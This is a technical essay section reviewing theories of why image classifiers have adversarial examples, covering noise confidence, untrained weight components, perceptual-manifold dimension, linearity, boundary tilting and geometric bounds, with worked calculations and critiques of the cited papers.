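$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_k\, \log q_\theta(k \mid u)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on photographs. In the second, $z$ is a noise image, made by blurring either uniform static or a photograph with its pixels shuffled. An attack moves $z$ to the nearby image $u$ on which the network is most confident, and training lowers that confidence. The paper also includes a simpler version without the attack. The table gives the average top probability for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the lowest possible value is 10 per cent.

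| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise attacked to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100's classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

The error on ordinary test photographs was 8.87 per cent for the first two networks and 8.44 per cent for the third. The networks could thus have low confidence on noise without losing accuracy, but ordinary training did not require this. This is the best experimental support for the view. For at least one kind of noise, it also eases the worry, raised by Dube's counting argument, that nobody could ever collect enough unnatural images to train on. The effect partly extended to adversarial examples, although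 the network had never trained on any, but not to photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look nothing like the noise.

### Random weights that training never changes

Adversarial examples lie close to photographs, where Hein's theorem has nothing to add. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that training can leave a network sensitive to small changes there too. Their network has $m$ hidden ReLU units and one output, whose sign gives the label:

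$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the first-layer weights of unit $i$, and the output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The crucial assumption is that all the training images lie in a subspace $P$ of pixel space. If pixel space has $d$ dimensions and $P$ has $d - \ell$, then the training images never vary in the $\ell$ directions at right angles to $P$.

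Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights of unit $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \sum_j L'\big(y_j N(x_j)\big)\, y_j\, u_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x_j > 0]\; x_j$$

$L'$ is the slope of the loss, $y_j = \pm 1$ is the label, and the bracket equals 1 if the unit is active on image $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. These factors are all numbers multiplying $x_j$, so the update is a weighted sum of training images and lies inside $P$. Each weight vector is the sum of a part inside $P$ and a part $\hat{w}_i$ at right angles to it. Training changes only the part inside $P$, so $\hat{w}_i$ keeps its random initial values however long training runs.

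These leftovers don't affect the output for any image in $P$, but they determine how the output changes when a perturbation moves the image out of $P$. At an image $x_0$ in $P$, the sensitivity in those directions is

$$\Pi_{P^\perp}\left(\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\right) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} u_i\, \hat{w}_i$$

Standard initialisation draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. With $k$ active units, each of the $\ell$ coordinates of this sum has variance $k/(md)$, so the sum's squared length is about $k\ell/(md)$. The calculation still holds after training because the active units depend only on the weights inside $P$, which are independent of the leftovers. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

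They calculated that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal directions contain 95 per cent of the variance. If the images did not vary at all in the remaining 2,856 and half the units were active, the sensitivity would be about 0.68. An output of 5 would then reach zero after a move of about 7, whereas an image with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 55.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label changes further along, so they also proved that a suitable perturbation changes it. When the output is positive, this perturbation is the sum of the $\hat{w}_i$ for units with negative $u_i$, minus the sum for units with positive $u_i$. Its direction is the same for every image in $P$, except that the sign reverses when the output is negative. This resembles the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in practice.

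However, the guarantee requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\ell = 2{,}856$, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond it. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When they made the initial first-layer weights smaller, it took larger perturbations out of the subspace to change the label, while the size needed within the subspace hardly changed.

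The proof is a special case of the dimpled manifold model, which holds that a network's decision boundary stays close to the surface where the photographs lie. It also gives the clearest example of an adversarial perturbation unrelated to anything the network learned. I doubt that it explains most adversarial perturbations, for several reasons.

Photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and the last 5 per cent of their variance still produces gradients. In a convolutional network, a first-layer filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. CIFAR-10 contains about 50 million patches of that size, and they vary in all 27 directions, so training can change every part of the filter.

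Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, should also shrink the parts of the initial weights that the training data leave unchanged towards zero. In this model, it multiplies them by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, they would shrink to about 14 per cent of their initial size after 40,000 steps. Hein and colleagues used a penalty of that strength for all their networks, and the ordinarily trained ones were still almost completely confident about adversarial examples.

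The most serious difficulty for this view is that some perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks start from independent random weights, the parts of those weights that training leaves unchanged are also independent, and in 2,856 dimensions two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. A perturbation built from the unchanged part of one network should therefore have almost no effect on another. Yet the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed at least 39 per cent of labels on networks they weren't computed for. Leftover randomness could still explain the responses that don't transfer, such as those to fooling images that work on only one copy of AlexNet.

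### How much of pixel space a class fills

The most ambitious recent version of the volume argument tries to measure the regions directly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as every valid image to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : q_\theta(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

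$D$ is the number of pixel values, and the threshold $p_0$ is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. To sample from this set, they start with uniform random noise, take a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the class, clip the result to the valid range, and repeat until the probability passes $p_0$. They collected a million samples for CIFAR-10 and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

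The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples' variance is spread over directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give exactly 3, while variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give about 2.2, so weak directions count for little.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first with probability $\mu^{-d}$. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large estimates as lower limits.

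They also measured CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions and so has no fixed list of classes. A caption's perceptual manifold is the set of all images whose internal representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. In the table, "PR" is the participation ratio and "2NN" is the nearest-neighbour estimate.

| Network and images | Pixel values | Perceptual manifold, PR | Perceptual manifold, 2NN | Natural images, PR | Natural images, 2NN |
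|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |
| CLIP, room and scene captions | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign a class with high confidence to exponentially many images that people would not put in that class. They call this "exponential misalignment" and propose it as the cause of adversarial examples. If the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat" fill nearly all of pixel space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

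CLIP gave essentially the same dimension for the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. So the large dimension can't come from the richness of a concept such as "bedroom". But the similarity threshold of 0.6 makes the CLIP result harder to interpret, because photographs that match a simple caption typically score only about 0.3, and white noise about 0.25. The measured set therefore consists of images that CLIP matches to the caption far more strongly than it matches typical photographs of bedrooms.

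The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds and that random images are further from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the ratio of 10 for photographs. The average squared distance from a static image to the sample the search reached rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

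For the most robust networks, the few classes with the lowest-dimensional manifolds also yielded recognisable samples. One network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced a horse, a dog and a deer from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another with 43 per cent robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable from manifolds with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

### Checking the distance formula

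Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and distance with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the cube of possible images. They estimate the expected squared distance from a random image as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

The first term comes from the $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. The second is the remaining distance along the ellipsoid's own $d$ directions if the image lies beyond its surface. $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In the simulation, the radii are uniformly distributed between 6 and 30, so $R_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{18^2 + 24^2/12} \approx 19.3$.

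At $d = 20$, the first term is $3{,}052/6 \approx 509$ and the second is zero, so the total is close to the simulated value of about 500. At $d = 3{,}060$, the first term is 2 and the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2 \approx 11$, so the total is about 13, roughly a quarter of the simulated value of about 50 for a nearly full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The error comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere with radius $R_{\text{eff}}$, which ignores how close its surface comes along the short axes. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these radii gives about 53, which agrees with the simulation. The main conclusion holds because the squared distance still falls about tenfold as the dimension rises.

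The toy model also misrepresents the volume of a real perceptual manifold. The manifold has to fit inside the cube of possible images, but with radii of this size, the full-dimensional ellipsoid has more than $10^{250}$ times the cube's volume.

### Are dimension and distance separate evidence?

A more basic problem is that every search starts from static. If it barely changes the static before stopping, the samples will be about as high-dimensional as static, whatever the network is like.

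Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a formula that makes it possible to check this. When one measures $Q$ quantities on $P$ samples from a source whose true dimension is $\gamma$, the measured participation ratio is roughly

$$\frac{1}{d_{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Independent static has no structure to limit $\gamma$, so the last term vanishes. A million samples of pure static should then give about 3,063 for images with 3,072 pixel values and about 130,800 for images with 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 for the ordinary ImageNet network. Assuming the ImageNet sample was also about a million, both figures match what one would get by measuring the starting images without running the search. The power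 spectra in their appendix also support this, because samples from ordinary networks have the flat spectrum of white noise.

Strikingly, a tiny change to almost any static image is enough to make an ordinary network produce a confident "cat". But the high dimension then follows largely from the small distance, so it tells us little more. The same explanation applies to the trends across the 18 networks. With a robust network, the search has to move the static a long way, and because the network's gradients guide every move towards the same class, the samples probably become more alike. Distance would then rise and dimension fall without the dimension causing anything.

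A natural control would be to measure the dimension again from different starting images. In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs instead of static, but measured only distances to the "truck" manifold. These were slightly shorter than the distances from static and closely related to them across networks. That makes static a reasonable substitute for photographs when measuring distance, but it doesn't show whether the dimension depends on the starting image.

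The comparison between networks has two further weaknesses. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60 to 70 per cent, while ordinary ones often exceed 95. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore selects unusually extreme images for a robust network but typical ones for an ordinary network. This could by itself make the robust network's sampled set smaller. The search also sometimes needed added noise or momentum, mostly on the more robust networks, so the sampling method was not identical across networks.

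The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets every image the network accepts against only natural photographs, although people also recognise drawings of cats and cats under a layer of faint static. If the network's set isn't empty, it always has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the confidence above the threshold. The same is presumably true of the images that people accept. The participation ratio instead measures how widely and evenly the samples spread.

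Earlier work by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, offers some independent support for the high dimension. They started from training photographs of other classes and searched random flat slices of pixel space for images that the network would assign to a chosen class. A slice and a class region usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, just as a line and a plane usually meet in three dimensions but two lines usually miss. For every CIFAR-10 class, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50 per cent confidence, so the class regions had an effective dimension of more than 3,000.

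Static can't explain this result, but the result doesn't fully separate dimension from distance. The method measures how many directions lead from the starting photograph to the target region, and a nearby region covers more directions than a distant one of the same size. As defined, the slices also extend beyond valid pixel values, where high confidence is easy to find, by Hein's theorem.

Fort and colleagues also found that more accurate networks had higher-dimensional regions, as did networks that were more robust to corrupted images. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks more robust to adversarial attacks had lower-dimensional ones. The results may be compatible, because robustness to blur or random noise is different from robustness to adversarial attacks, and the two groups measured dimension differently. But they are evidence against any general rule that higher-dimensional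 regions make a network worse.

The results for robust networks also raise a difficulty for the view that responses to unnatural images are mere artifacts. Adversarial training uses photographs and their close neighbours, so it doesn't constrain the output on static either. Yet after adversarial training, the nearest confident images that the search could find were at a squared distance of about 600 from the static, up from almost zero. That is more than the average of 512 between two random static images. A network's responses to static can therefore depend on what it learned from photographs, even though the loss doesn't constrain them.

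## The view that linearity and high dimension are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity and high dimension are enough to explain adversarial examples, without leftover random weights or any other special defect of training. A linear classifier adds up thousands of weighted pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the sum the same way can change it a great deal. Other researchers later proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples. The linear argument explains well why computed perturbations do more damage than random ones. The proofs are harder to apply to photographs, which probably don't meet their assumptions closely enough.

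### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier scores an image $x$ by the weighted sum $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation that raises the score most has the same form as in the fast gradient sign method, $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The change in the score is then

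$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With random signs instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon^2 w_i^2} \approx \epsilon m \sqrt{n}$$

This is exact if all the weights have the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3{,}072$. With $m = 0.1$ and the common limit $\epsilon = 8/255$, the computed perturbation shifts the score by about 9.6, and a random one typically shifts it by about 0.17. If the score is the gap between two logits, a shift of 9.6 multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 15,000, while a shift of 0.17 multiplies them by about 1.2. The ratio between the two shifts is $\sqrt{n}$, about 55 here, so it grows with the number of pixels.

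This view explains why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise far less harmful than a computed perturbation, and why training on random noise gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with every pixel randomly moved up or down by $\epsilon$, the one-step attack still fooled it on 86.2 per cent of digits, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without the noise. Training on one-step adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent.

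Linear classifiers are vulnerable too. One trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which a one-step attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised to 99 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way, because designers choose units such as ReLUs partly for their near-linear behaviour, which makes training easier. Their main evidence was the success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear. Near-linearity could also explain transfer. Classifiers fitted to the same task should end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one set is roughly aligned with another.

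"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable. A linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. A network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn it.

### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that more pixels need not make a linear classifier easier to fool, because the score $w \cdot x$ can grow as fast as the shift $\epsilon m n$. They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7 per cent at both sizes. Fooling it on 99 per cent of the digits took a perturbation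 with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The larger images were therefore no easier to attack.

They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels with static in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all the pixels on the right about equally. To move an image to the classifier's boundary, you have to turn its right half mid-grey, and people would also call that picture halfway between the classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension can't be sufficient for adversarial examples.

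A small calculation suggests what is missing from this view. Suppose each pixel's brightness varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a mean that is $\mu$ above a midpoint in one class and $\mu$ below it in the other. A classifier that weights all $n$ pixels equally labels a share $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma)$ of images correctly, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.0125$, which is about three brightness steps out of 255, a single pixel gives 52 per cent accuracy and 3,072 pixels give 99.7 per cent. An attack that moves every pixel 8/255, or 0.031, towards the other class more than cancels the 0.0125 offset and reduces accuracy almost to zero.

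Dimension matters because it lets a classifier become accurate by adding up differences too faint for people to notice, and an equally faint perturbation can reverse those differences. Enlarging a digit adds no new evidence because it only repeats pixels, and in the black-and-white problem the difference between the classes is very large. Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so the calculation overstates how quickly weak evidence accumulates in them.

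### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a class boundary lies at a shallow angle to the surface containing the data. This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose two numbers describe each image: $u$, with a standard deviation of 1, and $v$, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The classifier uses the sign of $u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tilt of the boundary.

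With no tilt, the boundary is the line $u = 0$, and an image at $u = 1$, $v = 0$ is one unit from it. With a tilt of $\theta$, the distance is $\cos\theta$, which for 81 degrees is only 0.16. The shortest way across now runs almost entirely along $v$, and is about 150 times as long as $v$'s standard deviation, so natural images would practically never contain such a change. The tilt hardly affects accuracy. If $u$ and $v$ follow independent normal distributions, the share of images whose label changes is

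$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u}\tan\theta\right)$$

or about 0.2 per cent here. If $v$ didn't vary at all, no label would change whatever the tilt, which is the situation in Melamed and colleagues' proof about weights at right angles to the data.

A tilt therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but that does not explain why training produces one. Tanay and Griffin attributed it to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set. In their black-and-white problem, they replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure static, which no classifier can label better than chance. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3 degrees from the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier labelled even the static training images correctly, tilted by 87 degrees, and became vulnerable to barely visible perturbations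 that looked like noise. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt, so some of the tilt improved accuracy.

The penalty protects against adversarial examples only if it applies to the pixels themselves. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images so that every direction had the same variance, the best classifier still had a test error of only 1.5 per cent, but a perturbation of around $10^{-18}$ could change its answer. The penalty may therefore fail to protect deep networks, which transform the pixels many times.

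They hypothesized that a similar tilt causes adversarial examples in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep adversarial perturbations closer to the image manifold. The same geometry may well apply to deep networks, but overfitting is a doubtful cause. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST have different chance patterns to overfit, yet Szegedy and colleagues found that slightly enlarged perturbations still transferred between them.

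### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that keeping errors away from nearly all the data in 500 dimensions is much harder than two-dimensional intuition suggests. Their data are points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point lies on. Points are drawn uniformly from each sphere, so no part of either is unusual.

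They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving the point back to its own sphere after each step, so every point the attack produced was as typical as any test point and its correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors in the trained networks.

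Their theorem relates $\mu(E)$, the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, to $d(E)$, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Up to a constant factor,

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal function above. The proof starts from a known geometric result: to keep errors as far as possible from everything else, one should gather them in a single round cap. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a cap holding a share $\mu(E)$ of the surface must begin at height $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))/\sqrt{n}$. Nearly all the other points are close to height zero, a short step below.

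With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a distance of $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues compared three architectures, including one with eight layers and 29 million weights, at stages of training when the error rate was high enough to measure. In all three, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that geometry allows for the network's error rate.

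The theorem doesn't explain why a network makes errors. Gilmer and colleagues studied this using a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. This network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. It reached such a solution when trained on an unlimited supply of points. When it was trained on only a million, 325 coefficients ended up outside the range, but it still made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attack can cause an error by rotating the point towards axes whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction.

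High dimension makes a small number of errors dangerous here, but it doesn't force a classifier to make them. One robust solution is to measure a point's distance from the centre and compare it with 1.15. This rule makes no errors, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can cause one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a nearly perfect classifier for this problem, even on attacked points. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an ideal model built to ignore rotations would have no adversarial examples on the spheres.

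### Bounds that cover every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this kind of argument to the whole cube of possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube, and that the images of class $c$ have a bounded density. Let $U_c$ be the highest density the class reaches, on a scale where uniform static has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to class $c$, then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different label with probability at least

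$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Their printed version has $2\pi\epsilon^2$ in the exponent, but the inequality they derive it from gives $\pi\epsilon^2$.

The fraction in the formula is the largest share of the cube's volume that can lie more than $\epsilon$ from a region filling at least half the cube. Multiplying it by $U_c$ gives an upper limit on the share of class $c$ that can be safe. For static, $U_c = 1$. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.7, and at $\epsilon = 1.7$ at most about one static image in 90,000 is safe.

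This is less alarming than it sounds, because the cube is only one unit wide. If a classifier only tests whether a single pixel is brighter than 0.5, every image is within 0.5 of a change in its answer. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the same classifier is vulnerable on only about 6 per cent of images of static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak for this norm and can't be improved much. It therefore can't show that classifiers are vulnerable at the usual benchmark limits.

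Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a different assumption: a generator $g$ produces every image from $d$ random numbers, $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in $z$ causes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, $\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le L\|z - z'\|_2$ for some constant $L$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images that a perturbation of size $\eta$ or less can move to another label is at least

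$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At $\eta = 2L$, this is about 83 per cent. The norm of $z$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}$, so if images are scaled to that norm and $L = 1$, the perturbation is 20 per cent of an image's norm for $d = 100$ and 2 per cent for $d = 10{,}000$. The generator can also produce the perturbed image. Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for transfer, in which two accurate classifiers must have perturbations of about this size that change both their labels.

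To see how close real networks come to the limit, they trained an image generator with $d = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and compared the bound with attacks on three classifiers. The table gives the perturbation size that is enough to change the predicted class for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of an image's typical norm.

| Classifier | Error rate | Theoretical limit | Perturbed image must come from the generator | Any perturbation |
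|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

Perturbations 500 times smaller than the limit fool the ordinary Wide ResNet, so the theorem explains very little of its vulnerability. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious, which would make the true limit lower, but probably not by a factor of hundreds. They also prove that any classifier can be modified, without changing its answers on generated images, so that the smallest arbitrary perturbation that fools it is at least half as large as the smallest of the kind in the fourth column. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the two columns differ by a factor of 30, so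 most of that gap is avoidable in principle.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people, who classify the same photographs. If geometry alone forced errors within 8/255 of most photographs, people would make those errors, but they still label most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fawzi and colleagues likewise concluded that if human vision resists small perturbations, a smooth generator with very many inputs cannot be a correct model of natural images.

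The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues has a similar problem with its bounded density. Guth and colleagues estimated that only about one in $10^{4,680}$ possible grey pictures of 64 by 64 pixels is a natural image. The density of natural images must therefore reach at least $10^{4,680}$ somewhere, and so must the density of at least one class. The theorem is informative only if $\pi\epsilon^2$ exceeds the natural logarithm of that number, about 10,800, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 59. This is almost as large as the longest diagonal of the cube, which runs from an all-black picture to an all-white one and has length 64.

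*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) shows that the bound is informative only when the mean squared change per pixel exceeds $\lambda_c/\pi$, where $\lambda_c$ is the logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixels. Guth and colleagues' estimate gives $\lambda_c \approx 2.6$, so the root mean square change must exceed 92 per cent of the full brightness range. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to data that lie on a thin surface, which lowers the density, but the bound then applies to noisy photographs.

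Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments also count against blaming dimension. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the norm of the image. MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the more general objection that, although most of a class region's volume is close to its boundary in high dimensions, this doesn't show that natural images are, since they could all be near the centre.

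Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the matter on image datasets directly. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of images that a classifier gets wrong, and $\mathcal{E}_\epsilon$ the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of it. The concentration function asks how small the second set can be if the first contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the data:

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \epsilon) = \inf\left\{\mu(\mathcal{E}_\epsilon) : \mu(\mathcal{E}) \ge \alpha\right\}$$

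Here $\mu$ is the probability distribution of the images. Any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\alpha$ must have an error rate of at least $h$ under attack. If $h$ is close to 1 even for small $\alpha$, the data are strongly concentrated and adversarial examples are inevitable.

Nobody can check every possible error set, so for L-infinity attacks the method considers only simple ones, each consisting of everything outside a collection of boxes. It searches for boxes that leave out a share $\alpha$ of the images, with as few of the remaining images as possible within $\epsilon$ of the region outside the boxes. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates.

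Mahloujifar and colleagues found that, in most of the settings they tested on standard image datasets, the robust models of the time made many more errors under attack than concentration required. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen from 46 to about 75 per cent, confirming that there was room for improvement. Their method shows only that there is somewhere harmless to put the errors. They warn that finding a classifier that puts them there may be much harder, or even infeasible.

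### Which solution gradient descent finds

On MNIST, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error depends on where the errors lie as well as how many there are. Gilmer and colleagues cut off 1 per cent of the digits with a flat boundary across the direction in which digits vary most, and the average distance to this set was 6.59. A similar boundary across a direction of low variance cut off only 0.01 per cent of the digits, but the average distance to that set was 0.084. For a trained convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was 1.3, about a fifth of the distance to the first set, although that set was larger.

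If the data allow something better, the training procedure must be part of the explanation. Gradient descent tends to arrive at some good fits rather than others, which researchers call its implicit bias. In a small demonstration on the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Because ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, it reduced that loss but raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps their attack could find errors again.

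*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weights a weighted average of several useful features. The resulting network is vulnerable to small L2 perturbations, although a robust network for the same data exists. The paper builds on an earlier proof that the implicit bias of gradient descent can produce networks that are perfectly accurate on clean data but not robust.

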